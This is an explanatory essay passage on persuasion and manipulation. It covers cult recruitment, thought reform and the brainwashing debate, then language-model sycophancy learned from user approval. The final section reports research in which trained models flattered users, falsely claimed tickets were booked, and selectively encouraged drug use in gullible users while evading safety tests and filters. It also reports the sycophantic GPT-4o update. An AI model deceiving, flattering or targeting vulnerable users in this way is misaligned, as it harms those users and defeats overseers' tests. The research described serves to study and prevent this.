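The members then showered Galanti with affection, a practice known as love-bombing. A woman called Jane told her that she was one of the most open people Jane had ever met. Galanti recognised the technique at once but was still pleased, because she thought the compliment was true. After she mentioned that she liked to dance, the group urged her to choreograph a number for its talent show. She had about five minutes to teach it to 15 people and thought it was rather silly, but at least a dozen people came up afterwards to praise it. Several members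 also told her how much she resembled them or someone they knew, but she found this too obvious to work.

Barker received the same treatment during her research. According to The Spectator's review of her book (1984), members in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose, and members in San Francisco gave her a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

A full timetable left guests little time to think about any of this. Galanti's days at Camp K included three lectures of an hour or more, each with songs before and after, as well as games, films, performances and group discussions. Barker remembers members at the camp asking guests about their dreams before breakfast and interpreting them.

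Constant company had a similar effect. Edwards said he could not go to the bathroom alone, and that when he phoned home a member put her ear close to the receiver. A guest who is never alone can't easily discuss his doubts with another guest who shares them or ask a friend's opinion, and members can answer each doubt as it comes up.

Being in a group also changed what guests said. On Saturday evening, Galanti's group took turns naming the best part of the day. Others chose a lecture or the film about the church. Galanti had most enjoyed the volleyball. Nobody had told her what to say, but she thought volleyball would sound shallow, so she said she had enjoyed meeting so many nice people.

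The church revealed its doctrine gradually. Edwards first heard that God wanted people to love one another and end poverty, which few idealistic graduates would dispute. The church told him only after he had proved his obedience that the Messiah was a Korean businessman and that deceiving outsiders was acceptable because they belonged to Satan. He would probably have laughed at both ideas if he had heard them at the start.

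Each invitation also required Edwards to decide only about the next few days or weeks. He agreed to a dinner, a weekend, a week and then three weeks, and during that time he never had to decide whether to join the Unification Church. This resembles the small first requests in Whitty's account of romance fraud, and it is just as hard to tell whether each yes made the next more likely or only showed the members that he was willing.

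Hunger and lack of sleep, to which some popular accounts also attributed the church's success, can't explain why guests at a comfortable weekend camp decided to stay. Galanti looked for both and found neither. She stayed in bed until 8:30 or 9:00, and her hosts fed her three meals and about two snacks a day. Edwards describes exhaustion and a poor diet, but mostly after he had joined and was working 17-hour stretches. These conditions may have made it harder for members to leave.

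Galanti left without accepting any of the doctrine, but she had become fond of Jane and another woman. She told the friend who picked her up, "Remind me again what's so bad about the Moonies." She concluded that the members reached people through their emotions first, and that belief came later for those who stayed long enough. She counted her fondness for her hosts as evidence that they had influenced her, though they may just have been likeable. She also noticed that she had stopped thinking about abuses she had known of before she arrived, which is stronger evidence of influence.

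### What happened to a thousand guests

*Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) recounts how Barker's study of the British church began. A member complained to her that a sociologist was about to give a paper on the church based on the media and one disaffected former member. She replied that the church did not let researchers in, and he asked whether she would do a study if it did. She spent about two years negotiating her terms, which included independent funding and a list of all the British members from which to choose interviewees at random.

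Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and she gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups outside the church. *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, a catalogue entry by Field, lists responses from 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend one.

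Barker also tracked more than a thousand people who attended a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join. About 8 percent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 percent were still members two years later.

Other writers report these results differently. The *Spectator* review says 10 percent joined for more than a week, which probably includes people who joined but left within days. Iannaccone says "fewer than 25 percent", with 5 percent still full-time members after a year. Barker's own papers support the lower figures. She writes in both 1986 and 2011 that 90 percent did not join and that most of those who did had left within two years. The accounts differ mainly about the first few weeks, and in all of them no more than about one guest in twenty stayed in the church for long.

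The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 104 potential recruits in the United States at around the same time, and Barker describes his results as remarkably similar to hers. A similar rate would mean that about ten of the 104 joined. With a group that small, the true rate could be anywhere between about 5 and 17 percent, so American workshops may have been somewhat more effective than British ones without the difference showing up in Galanter's results.

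Barker depended on the church for access and has had to answer accusations that it was using her. It isn't clear whether this would have raised or lowered her figures. The church liked to exaggerate its success, which would favour a high count of joiners, but a low count helped it answer the charge of brainwashing.

### Two readings of the same figures

In the 1970s, anxious parents heard that the church's techniques were almost impossible to resist or undo, and some paid tens of thousands of dollars to have their adult children kidnapped. Barker's figures are strong evidence against this claim. Nine in ten guests went home after a weekend in the supposed brainwashing environment, and most of the rest left on their own within two years, so the techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. She concluded that mind control could not adequately explain why people became members, but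 not that the recruiters had no influence. She expected both total control and completely free choice to be wrong as explanations, and tried to work out how the person and the surroundings together led to membership.

Her critics find the same figures alarming. They say that no serious expert ever claimed mind control works on everyone, and that a painkiller can be effective even if it fails some patients. They find it remarkable that nearly 4 percent of people who went away for one weekend were still members two years later. They compare this with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where by their estimate about 1 percent of the audience came forward to commit themselves to Christ and then returned to the same jobs and families.

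The comparison with Graham is weak because most uninterested people had dropped out before the workshop. A workshop guest had usually met members already, visited a centre and agreed to spend at least a couple of days with them, while someone at a rally may have come with a friend for the evening. Iannaccone, citing Barker's work, says that fewer than one in 200 people who visited a centre were still in the movement two years later. This is less than half the rate at Graham's rallies, although joining the church full-time was a much bigger step. Whether 4 percent is high or low depends largely on the stage of recruitment at which one starts counting.

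The critics also argue that the more serious control happened after the weekend, during the further courses and months of communal life that nearly everyone who was a member after two years had been through. This is reasonable, but it makes the 4 percent weaker evidence of the weekend's influence. The weekend itself persuaded about one guest in ten to try membership.

Neither side's percentages can show how much the techniques increased recruitment. Measuring that would require sending similar people to two kinds of weekend, one with love-bombing and constant company and one with only the lectures and volleyball. Nobody seems to have done this, and many of the 10 percent who joined might have joined anyway, for the doctrine or the company. Barker thinks writers have often overlooked how much the religious teaching itself attracted people.

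A low success rate also doesn't mean that those who joined chose freely. Most people who receive a romance fraudster's first message never pay him, but that doesn't show that those who do pay chose freely. Edwards's hosts misled him about who they were, which would be trickery however rarely it worked. Barker's figures measure how often the recruiters succeeded, but they are little evidence of whether the recruiters manipulated people under the definition used for fraud.

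Critics also argue that London was the wrong place to study recruitment. Boonville was reputed to be the church's most systematic and effective camp, and many of the worried parents who shaped public opinion had children who had been there. Galanter's results suggest that American workshops generally were not vastly more effective than British ones, but Boonville could still have been an exception. If it was, parents who knew only Boonville would have overestimated how effectively the church recruited elsewhere, and British figures would understate the danger to someone like Edwards.

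### How a method that usually fails can sustain a group

The table applies Barker's percentages to exactly 1,000 guests.

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Attend a weekend workshop | 1,000 |
| Join | about 100 |
| Stay for more than a week | about 80 |
| Still members after two years | just under 40 |

More than 960 of the 1,000 did not stay in the church after the workshop, although they may all have enjoyed the same songs and compliments as those who did.

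Suppose a church has 150 established members, about the size of the British church, and loses 40 of them each year. Barker once told a radio audience that the British church had fewer than 150 members, which angered listeners who were sure it had hundreds. One year's workshops eventually supply almost enough people to replace the 40 who leave. Filling those workshops takes fewer than seven guests a year from each member. If only one in 200 visitors to a centre stays for two years, the church needs around 8,000 visitors a year. That is about one a week for each member, which is manageable for people who spend much of their time recruiting.

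The church could also benefit from people who later left. Former members in the United States said they had been told to raise at least $100 a day. Someone who met that target every day for seven months, the length of Edwards's stay, would bring in about $21,000. As in Herley's model of fraud, failed recruitment attempts matter little if each one costs almost nothing and the occasional success is valuable enough.

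High turnover also explains how such a small church could worry so many families. Barker estimates that it never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 or more people may have passed through during the 1970s. Most of those who joined later left, and Barker adds that a large majority of the first generation born into the church have left too.

### What required a house full of people

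Some of the recruiters' methods needed only words. By letter or telephone, members could flatter a newcomer, claim to have a lot in common with him or hold back the stranger doctrines. They could also teach him how to interpret his family's objections. When a soldier in Oklahoma wrote to his family about his conversion, his mother replied that he was a fanatic. He was hurt, but Kim had taught him to expect suffering as he came closer to God, so he took her letter as a sign that he was on the right path.

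Full commitment took more than this. Kim's first American followers said they believed her many months before they gave her their time and money. They began giving only after she moved into one couple's home, a few dozen yards from the other two women. Lofland and Stark describe a similar change in the German immigrant's sister, who resisted moving into the communal house for 11 months. Two months after she moved in, she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication. Believers who stayed away remained what the researchers call "partisan spectators".

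Living together gave the group advantages that one persuasive friend would lack. When someone's faith wavered, a firmer believer was always nearby. Members could interpret a small household mishap as an attack by evil spirits as it happened, and a newcomer heard everyone around him agree. The house also provided food, a bed and work, so anyone who left the church had to find all three elsewhere.

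The camps provided a temporary version of this life. Edwards was 90 miles from the city without his own car, and Galanti's dance took 15 people to perform and an audience to applaud. The scammers who filled a WhatsApp group with invented investors could fake that approval, but they couldn't stop their target from putting down the phone and asking her sister's opinion.

Galanti's own recovery took one conversation, an interview with a former deprogrammer the day after the camp. When Galanti asked what she did in a deprogramming, the woman replied that she had been doing it with Galanti as they talked. She had reminded Galanti of the long hours of fundraising, the divided families and the leaders' wealth, which Galanti had known about before the weekend but had stopped thinking about at the camp.

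## Thought reform and the dispute over brainwashing

Most people who joined the Unification Church soon left, but some stayed for decades, and in a few other groups, staying led to members' deaths. The popular explanation for why people stay is brainwashing. The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word into English in the early 1950s as a translation of the colloquial Chinese phrase *hsi nao*, literally "wash brain". According to *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* (Anthony and Robbins, 2004), Hunter was also a publicist for the CIA. He claimed that the Chinese Communists could turn a captive into a "human robot" with new beliefs. Psychiatrists and psychologists who interviewed released prisoners found less dramatic effects.

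### Forty people in Hong Kong

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton stopped in Hong Kong in January 1954 on his way home from helping to examine American prisoners released after the Korean War. He had planned a brief visit but stayed for 17 months. For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961), he interviewed 25 Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had gone through a similar programme, mostly at universities or "revolutionary colleges". Lifton preferred "thought reform", a translation of the government's name for the programme, to "brainwashing", which suggested a magical and irresistible power that he did not find.

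He usually spent 15 to 20 hours with each Westerner, often starting within days of their release. When he visited many of them three or four years later, he noticed that they had begun to rearrange their memories, so the early interviews are especially valuable. The Chinese interviewees are less representative. Most had left the mainland years before, often because they had reacted badly to thought reform, and people it had won over would have had less reason to leave.

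One of the Westerners was a French doctor whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent. He had practised in China for 20 years when five men with revolvers arrested him in Shanghai. His eight cellmates sat in a circle around him, shouted that he was a spy and told him to confess. Officials questioned him at night, his cellmates harangued him by day, and he did not sleep for eight days and nights. His hands were chained behind his back, so he had to eat from a bowl like a dog. He invented a spy ring to satisfy the judge, who rejected the story because the details didn't fit together.

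After about two months, the officials removed his chains, spoke kindly to him and promised to release him if he confessed fully and reformed. He then spent 10 to 16 hours a day in group study, in which prisoners read Communist texts aloud and criticised one another's opinions. At times he felt that he really was a criminal. He described this to Lifton as "a special kind of belief", which he accepted because disagreeing always brought more trouble.

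In Hong Kong, Vincent's beliefs depended on whom he was with. He admitted his crimes at dinner with a Chinese merchant he took for a Communist. The next day he denied them in a letter to his wife and over lunch with some Jesuit friends. "When I feel safe I am on one side," he explained. New information also weakened what he had learned in prison. He had heard there that France was making no progress, but in the harbour he saw a new air-conditioned French steamer. After a few weeks he was calling his captors cruel, though he also missed the films and discussions in prison, where every problem had an answer.

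### Lifton's eight themes

Lifton used "totalism" to mean an all-or-nothing belief system that is meant to govern every part of a person's life. He proposed eight themes for judging how close any environment comes to it.

| Theme | Meaning | Example from Chinese thought reform |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what people hear and say, and eventually what they tell themselves | Vincent's cellmates noted his words, movements and expressions and reported them to officials |
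| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous and serve a higher purpose | The cellmates' anger at Vincent looked spontaneous, but officials were instructing their leader |
| Demand for purity | Everything is either pure or corrupt, and people must keep purging themselves | If Vincent took up too much room while sleeping, this was "imperialistic expansion" |
| Cult of confession | People must go on confessing, even to things they have not done | After two years, Vincent added to his crimes to show that he trusted the people |
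| Sacred science | The doctrine is both holy and scientifically certain | When Vincent wondered why China had not seized all capitalist property, his cellmates treated this as a "problem" to solve |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases put an end to thought | "Bourgeois mentality" was enough to dismiss a wish for individual expression |
| Doctrine over person | People reinterpret their own experience to fit the doctrine | Vincent had told an acquaintance the price of shoes, and learned to call this "economic intelligence" |
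| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist | Some political prisoners faced execution in two years' time unless they reformed |

Lifton warned that no environment is completely totalist and that many fairly moderate ones show some of the signs. He gave no scores or cut-off, so two people could apply his themes to the same group and disagree. The themes are good for describing what a group does to its members, but they can't show which of these practices, if any, make people stay.

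Lifton's own cases suggest that even the full set seldom produced lasting converts. As Anthony and Robbins point out, most of his Western subjects confessed to survive. Only a few changed their convictions much, chiefly a missionary's daughter he calls Miss Darrow and a Jesuit he calls Father Simon. Lifton thought both had been unusually prone to guilt and to all-or-nothing commitments long before their arrest.

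### Coercive persuasion

*Coercive Persuasion* (1961), by the psychologist Edgar Schein and two collaborators, concerns a small number of American civilians whom the Chinese imprisoned between 1950 and 1956. Schein divided the process into three stages: unfreezing, in which pressure loosens a prisoner's beliefs; changing, in which he adopts new ones; and refreezing, in which the people around him confirm them. Vincent's experience fits these stages quite well. The chains and sleeplessness wore him down, the kinder treatment gave him a reason to learn the officials' point of view, and his cellmates approved when he expressed it.

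Schein thought imprisonment so important that he included it in his definition of coercive persuasion. According to Anthony and Robbins, he also found that prisoners of war stayed alert and rational during indoctrination, and he considered the programme a relative failure given the effort the Chinese put into it.

### Groups that hold no one by force

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Margaret Singer, the sociologist Richard Ofshe and others applied these ideas to new religious groups and other organisations that people could leave. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* (Ofshe and Singer, 1986) identifies three things that together can turn a person into a "highly deployable agent" of an organisation. The person accepts the organisation's worldview, other members monitor him and report back, and the organisation rewards or punishes him psychologically, socially or materially.

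None of the three requires physical confinement. The encyclopedia entry *Extreme Influence* likewise defines coercive persuasion as a programme that uses coercion, persuasion "and/or" manipulation by other people and groups, so imprisonment is no longer necessary. Singer went further and wrote that the newer programmes could create a bond "far more powerful than gun-at-the-head methods of influence".

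The theory now had to explain why people stayed in open groups when, unlike Vincent in his cell, they could leave on any day. It also became easier to test, because researchers could count how many people left.

Experts testifying against religious groups soon brought the new version into court, citing Lifton and Schein. In 1988 the California Supreme Court appeared to accept that Lifton and Schein's work showed brainwashing to be highly effective, but a federal court was more doubtful in 1990.

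Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, turned similar ideas into a checklist. Lifton's book was instrumental in his own deprogramming in 1976, as Hassan recalls in *Robert Jay Lifton's Eight Criteria of Thought Reform*. His BITE model sorts a group's methods into four kinds of control:

- **Behaviour:** deciding where members live, how much they sleep and how they spend their time and money.
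- **Information:** deceiving members, and keeping them from outside sources and critics.
- **Thought:** teaching members stock phrases and ways to shut out doubt.
- **Emotion:** making members feel guilty, and afraid of what will happen if they leave.

When Chris Edwards phoned home from Boonville, the member who put her ear to the receiver was controlling information. The model is easier to remember than Lifton's themes, and it can help a worried relative decide what to ask about, but it has had little independent testing. Hassan evaluated it with a survey for his 2020 doctoral dissertation, but a survey at one point in time can't establish that these controls make people stay. To test that, researchers would have to follow members of more and less controlling groups and see who left.

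### The case against brainwashing

Critics of the theory begin with how few people these groups recruited and kept. Barker found that few workshop guests joined and fewer stayed. *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, a sceptical collection of research notes, quotes a 1991 article by the sociologist James Richardson, who put the American membership of the Hare Krishnas and the Unification Church at no more than two or three thousand each. A technique that worked on almost anyone should have produced much larger groups. This is a strong argument against irresistible recruitment, but a weaker one against the claim that a group can trap the few who remain.

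Most people who left also did so without help. In Barker's figures, a little over 60 percent of those who joined had left within two years. Bob and Gretchen Passantino, quoted in the same notes, report that deprogrammers claimed a 65 percent success rate and argue that many more members than that left by themselves. Barker's figures don't quite support this argument, since the two rates are about the same and deprogramming took much less time. Still, the number who left unaided shows that members did not generally need someone else to restore their ability to decide.

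Another objection is that much of the evidence for brainwashing came from former members, and deprogrammers had told many of them that they had been brainwashed. In the preface to the 1989 edition of his book, Lifton writes that he had heard deprogrammers were using his chapter on the eight themes. If a former member learned the themes during deprogramming and then described her group in those terms, her account is not independent evidence that the themes are right, though she may still be describing events accurately. Lifton had also heard that cult leaders were studying the chapter, apparently to show that their groups were different.

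Current members aren't neutral witnesses either, because they have reasons to say they stay freely. The best evidence comes from records that people made at the time and from researchers who lived with a group, as Barker did.

Critics also object that Singer took a theory about prisoners and applied it to people who were free to leave. Richardson describes a court brief in which scholars argued that the earlier programmes relied on force and fear, and had not worked very well even then. Anthony and Robbins add that the prisoners of war who went beyond forced compliance had already been somewhat sympathetic to Communist ideas.

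Some supporters of the theory had cited hypnosis instead of force as the means of control. Ofshe, for instance, told a court that hypnosis was central to auditing, the Church of Scientology's form of counselling. Anthony and Robbins reply that hypnosis can't make people act against their own interests for long. They also argue that observers have no reliable way to tell whether someone is hypnotised, so nobody could disprove a claim like Ofshe's.

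In the 1989 preface to his book, Lifton describes cults as groups that have a charismatic leader, exploit ordinary members, and use patterns of thought reform like those in the book. His research supports the critics' view that thought reform seldom converts people, but he thought groups without prisons could practise it.

The critics give more weight to what people wanted before they joined. Anthony and Robbins cite Robert Wuthnow's survey of the San Francisco area in the early 1970s, which measured whether people had heard of new religions, held liberal social attitudes and had few ties such as a marriage or a settled career. Among those who scored high on all three, seven in eight were attracted to Eastern religious groups and half had taken part in one. Stress and dissatisfaction made little difference unless people were already open to such ideas.

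This is good evidence that recruits were not a random selection of the public. But the groups included Zen and yoga, and attending a yoga class takes much less commitment than handing over one's savings. The survey also measured attitudes and participation at the same time, so taking part could have made some people more liberal. And someone looking for a spiritual community can still be manipulated by the one she finds, just as someone looking for love can be deceived by a fraudster.

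### The American Psychological Association's memo

In the 1980s, Singer chaired an American Psychological Association (APA) task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. In May 1987, the APA board responsible for social and ethical questions rejected the task force's report for lacking scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. In its memo, the board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

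The board had rejected one report and left the wider question open. Critics of the brainwashing theory tend to cite the rejection, while supporters cite the sentence about insufficient information. Earlier that year, the APA had joined a brief to the California Supreme Court that attacked the theory, and then withdrew. Iannaccone notes that the American Sociological Association and the Society for the Scientific Study of Religion also agreed to support a brief against the theory.

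By then both sides had a stake in the dispute. Richardson pointed out that Singer earned a considerable part of her income from court cases about cults. Barker admitted in a 1995 address that social scientists had sometimes withheld unfavourable information about new religions because they feared that others would use it to justify deprogramming. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of* (2020) notes that even the choice between "cult" and "new religious movement" had become a sign of allegiance.

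### Exit costs

In the late 1990s, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki restated the theory to explain why people feel trapped in a group they are officially free to leave. He argued that brainwashing happens after people join and works by raising the exit cost, or how hard it is to leave. Low recruitment therefore doesn't contradict his version of the theory, even if nine guests in ten go home without joining.

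Zablocki compared such members to abused wives. Fear makes leaving seem harder to a woman whose husband abuses her, yet some women overcome it and go. He therefore denied that people lose their free will when leaving seems very hard. He also thought that brainwashing would be worthwhile for a group only if indoctrinating members took less time and effort than it saved on surveillance, since members who are afraid to leave need less watching.

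Anthony objected that Zablocki had no testable way to tell when someone's commitment had become involuntary. Zablocki replied that exit costs can be measured in principle. If a member says one year that she would leave for $10,000, and a year later that she would want $100,000, her exit cost has gone up.

It is hard to tell why her price for leaving went up. She may have become terrified of damnation, or she may have made good friends and come to enjoy her work. A happily married person would also want a great deal of money to leave their spouse. The price reflects both the benefits of staying and the penalties for leaving, and only the penalties suggest a trap. A researcher would have to separate the two, for example by asking what she expects to happen to her if she leaves.

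Some obstacles to leaving a group don't depend on indoctrination. A member who has stopped believing may still have no savings and nowhere else to live, much as Jean Booth had nowhere to go without Donnie.

People born into a group provide useful evidence in this dispute because nobody had to recruit them. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) reports on interviews by Nicole Shoenberger and Chris Grayburn with former members who had grown up in such groups. These former members found it much harder to leave and build a new life than people who had joined as adults. Breaking with their parents was especially difficult, and many delayed leaving because of it. The study covers only people who left, so it can't show how many others stayed for the same reason.

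### Bounded choice and Heaven's Gate

In *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (Lalich, 2004), the sociologist Janja Lalich starts from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people choose sensibly among the options they can see, using the information they have, rather than considering every possible option. A group that controls both the options its members see and the information they have can lead them to a terrible decision that seems reasonable to them.

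Lalich's example is Heaven's Gate. Its founders, Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, met in Houston in the early 1970s and came to believe they were the two messengers in the Book of Revelation. They taught that a spaceship would take them and their followers to a physical heaven called the Next Level. Their first four public meetings in California, Oregon and Colorado attracted more than 100 followers. In March 1997, Applewhite and 38 followers, some of whom had been waiting for the spaceship for more than 20 years, killed themselves in a mansion in California.

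Lalich describes four parts of the group that reinforced one another:

- **Charismatic authority** was the followers' emotional bond with the leaders, who stayed away for long periods and so seemed more mysterious.
- **The transcendent belief system** promised salvation and laid down how to earn it, by overcoming every human habit and emotion.
- **Systems of control** were the explicit rules. Followers at one time had to report to a central post every 12 minutes, and there were rules for the diameter of a pancake and the amount of toothpaste on a brush.
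- **Systems of influence** were the pressures that members put on one another. They were always to ask themselves what their "Older Member", meaning one of the leaders, would have them do.

The leaders seldom gave direct orders. They said what they were going to do and told their followers to decide for themselves, though everyone knew what the right decision was. Lalich calls this the illusion of choice.

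She also calls the group a self-sealing system, because its beliefs could explain almost any experience. Many followers had felt out of place in ordinary society. The group taught them that they felt this way because they were not human, but members of an extraterrestrial crew sent to Earth for training. Feeling more alienated therefore made the teaching seem truer.

The group did not originally plan suicide. It had promised its members that they would overcome death, and for years they expected to board the spaceship in their living bodies. Later they came to regard the body as a "vehicle" that they could leave behind. Nettles had died in 1985, and by 1997 Applewhite had told some followers that he thought he was dying. One follower wrote that once Applewhite was gone, "there is nothing left here on the face of the Earth for me". As she saw it, she could either go home with her family or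 stay behind alone on a planet she had learned to despise.

The followers' writings and farewell videos date from before the deaths, so hindsight couldn't have affected them, and they suggest that members didn't feel forced. But Heaven's Gate is famous because of how it ended, and most people who joined it did not die. The group shrank by half or more in 1976, when the leaders gathered their followers at a camp in Wyoming and imposed strict rules. Doubters kept leaving or being sent away. As in the compounds' selection funnel, these departures left the people on whom the methods worked best.

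Lalich concludes that a truly devoted member has no choices except those the group provides. Yet at least one long-time member left only a few years before the suicides. His departure shows that the conclusion is too strong, unless leaving counts as proof that he was not truly devoted. In that case, the conclusion is true by definition and explains nothing. It seems right to say only that the longer people live with one source of information and one set of friends, the harder it is for them to imagine living any other way.

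### What survives of the theory

Few people still defend Hunter's idea of the human robot. Vincent's captors could chain him, keep him awake and control everything he heard for more than three years, yet his new beliefs began to fade within weeks of his release. If that treatment did not reliably convert people, a cult's weekend of songs and compliments is unlikely to, and Zablocki and Lalich do not claim that it does.

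The critics' evidence is mostly about joining, so it doesn't rule out a weaker explanation of why some people stay in groups that harm them. Isolation cuts members off from friends who might question the group's account. Control of information keeps them from seeing the kind of evidence that Vincent found in Hong Kong harbour, and the prospect of what they would lose by leaving can keep people in the group after they have stopped believing. Individual cases and interviews provide reasonable evidence for each of these, but no study seems to have measured how much each one matters. Such a study would need to follow people from the day they joined, including those who left after a week.

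The three also call for different kinds of help. A member who still believes may need outside information and someone she trusts to discuss it with, while one who has stopped believing may mainly need a place to live.

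## Flattery and manipulation learned from user approval

Romance fraudsters and religious recruiters flatter people to get money or members. A language model can learn to flatter them without anyone planning it, because developers train models on people's approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The result is sycophancy, in which the model agrees with, flatters or validates users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

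### How approval turns into agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this mathematically. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training an assistant on people's ratings. A second program, the reward model, learns from those ratings to score answers, and its scores then guide the training.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare an answer that agrees with him to one that corrects him. In the most widely used version of the method, the reward model sets the gap between the two scores to match the raters' odds. If 60 percent prefer the agreeing answer, the odds are 60 to 40, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Ideally, training then changes the model's probabilities according to this rule:

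new probability is proportional to old probability × *e*^(*β* × score).

Here *β* is how hard the training pushes the model towards high scores. With a gap of 0.41, each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The table shows the effect on a model that originally agreed with the false belief 20 percent of the time.

| *β* | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
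| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

These starting figures are invented, but they show how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. If 60 percent of raters had preferred the correction, the same training would have improved the model, and at a *β* of 5, agreement would have fallen to about 3 percent.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. For each of many questions that included a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

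The researchers suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, since someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that matches it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users are riskier training data than ratings from hired raters, because the user rating an answer is nearly always the person who asked the question.

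### Who pays for a higher average

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot about a plan. The plan is harmless for 950 of them, but the other 50 are about to do themselves serious damage, for instance by sending their savings to someone they have never met. An honest model gets a thumbs-up from 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. A flattering model gets 74 and 80 percent.

| Model | Approvals from the 950 | Approvals from the 50 | Total |
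|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 665 | 20 | 685 |
| Flatters everyone | 703 | 40 | 743 |

Training would favour the flattering model and treat the extra approval from the 50 as an improvement. Even if all 50 realised what had happened and withdrew their approval, the flattering model would still lead by 703 to 685.

Now suppose most people dislike being flattered, so that only 60 percent of the 950 approve of it. Flattering everyone then gets only 610 approvals, fewer than honesty does. But a model that was honest with the 950 and flattered only the 50 would get 705, more than with either of the other approaches. To do this, it would have to tell the two groups apart.

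### The two percent

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce exactly this kind of model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, who were themselves played by language models and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained it on those ratings and repeated the process. They used four settings:

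- **Therapy:** a user wanted to do something harmful, such as return to a drug, and liked being encouraged.
- **Booking:** the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see.
- **Advice:** a user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- **Politics:** a user's question revealed an opinion, which might be extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy model encouraged drug use and violence, and the political one agreed with even the most extreme views. The booking model falsely told users that their tickets were booked. In the advice setting, the model left out the dangers, and far more users went ahead.

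In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers thought this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so they reran that experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The background notes for those users contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give the 2 percent harmful encouragement while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice.

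Scam compounds screen their targets deliberately. The model became sensitive to signs of gullibility without being told to look for them, because reacting to them raised its score. Herley's reasoning about when a target is worth a fraudster's effort applies here. In the example with 1,000 people, flattering someone vulnerable raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points, and flattering someone who dislikes it lowers the chance by 10. Flattery therefore raises the average chance of approval whenever a user is more than 20 percent likely to be vulnerable, and the model can learn that threshold through training without anyone calculating it.

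A scam compound has no use for the people it rejects as targets, but the model kept serving such users well. This makes the model harder to catch, because most users would have honestly reported that it gave good advice.

The simulation made the task easier because real users don't come with notes about their character. Williams and colleagues report that the effect persisted when the notes did not call these users gullible, but the model still had some consistent clue to use. The users' ratings were also a language model's predictions of how people would respond. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often training on real feedback does.

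### Remedies that partly failed

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. The therapy model remained harmful even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, though it did better on standard safety tests.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead began talking users out of their trips, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter would classify a remark like that as harmless. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the borderline ones that remained were enough to teach the model the harmful behaviour.

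Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the therapy model's scores were the same as the original model's. The tests did not include the kind of user who set off the behaviour, so they had little chance of finding it.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, about five months after the study appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

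OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company relied too much on short-term feedback when it adjusted the model's personality, which made its answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gives more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

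This is close to what Williams's team had warned about, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no results from retraining the model without the thumbs data. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required for a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the update had been trained to increase. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update.

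By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a roughly day-long return to the previous version. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI found the fault within days largely because it affected so many users. If the update had flattered only two users in every hundred, as Williams's therapy model did, far fewer people would have complained, and the averages would have looked even better.

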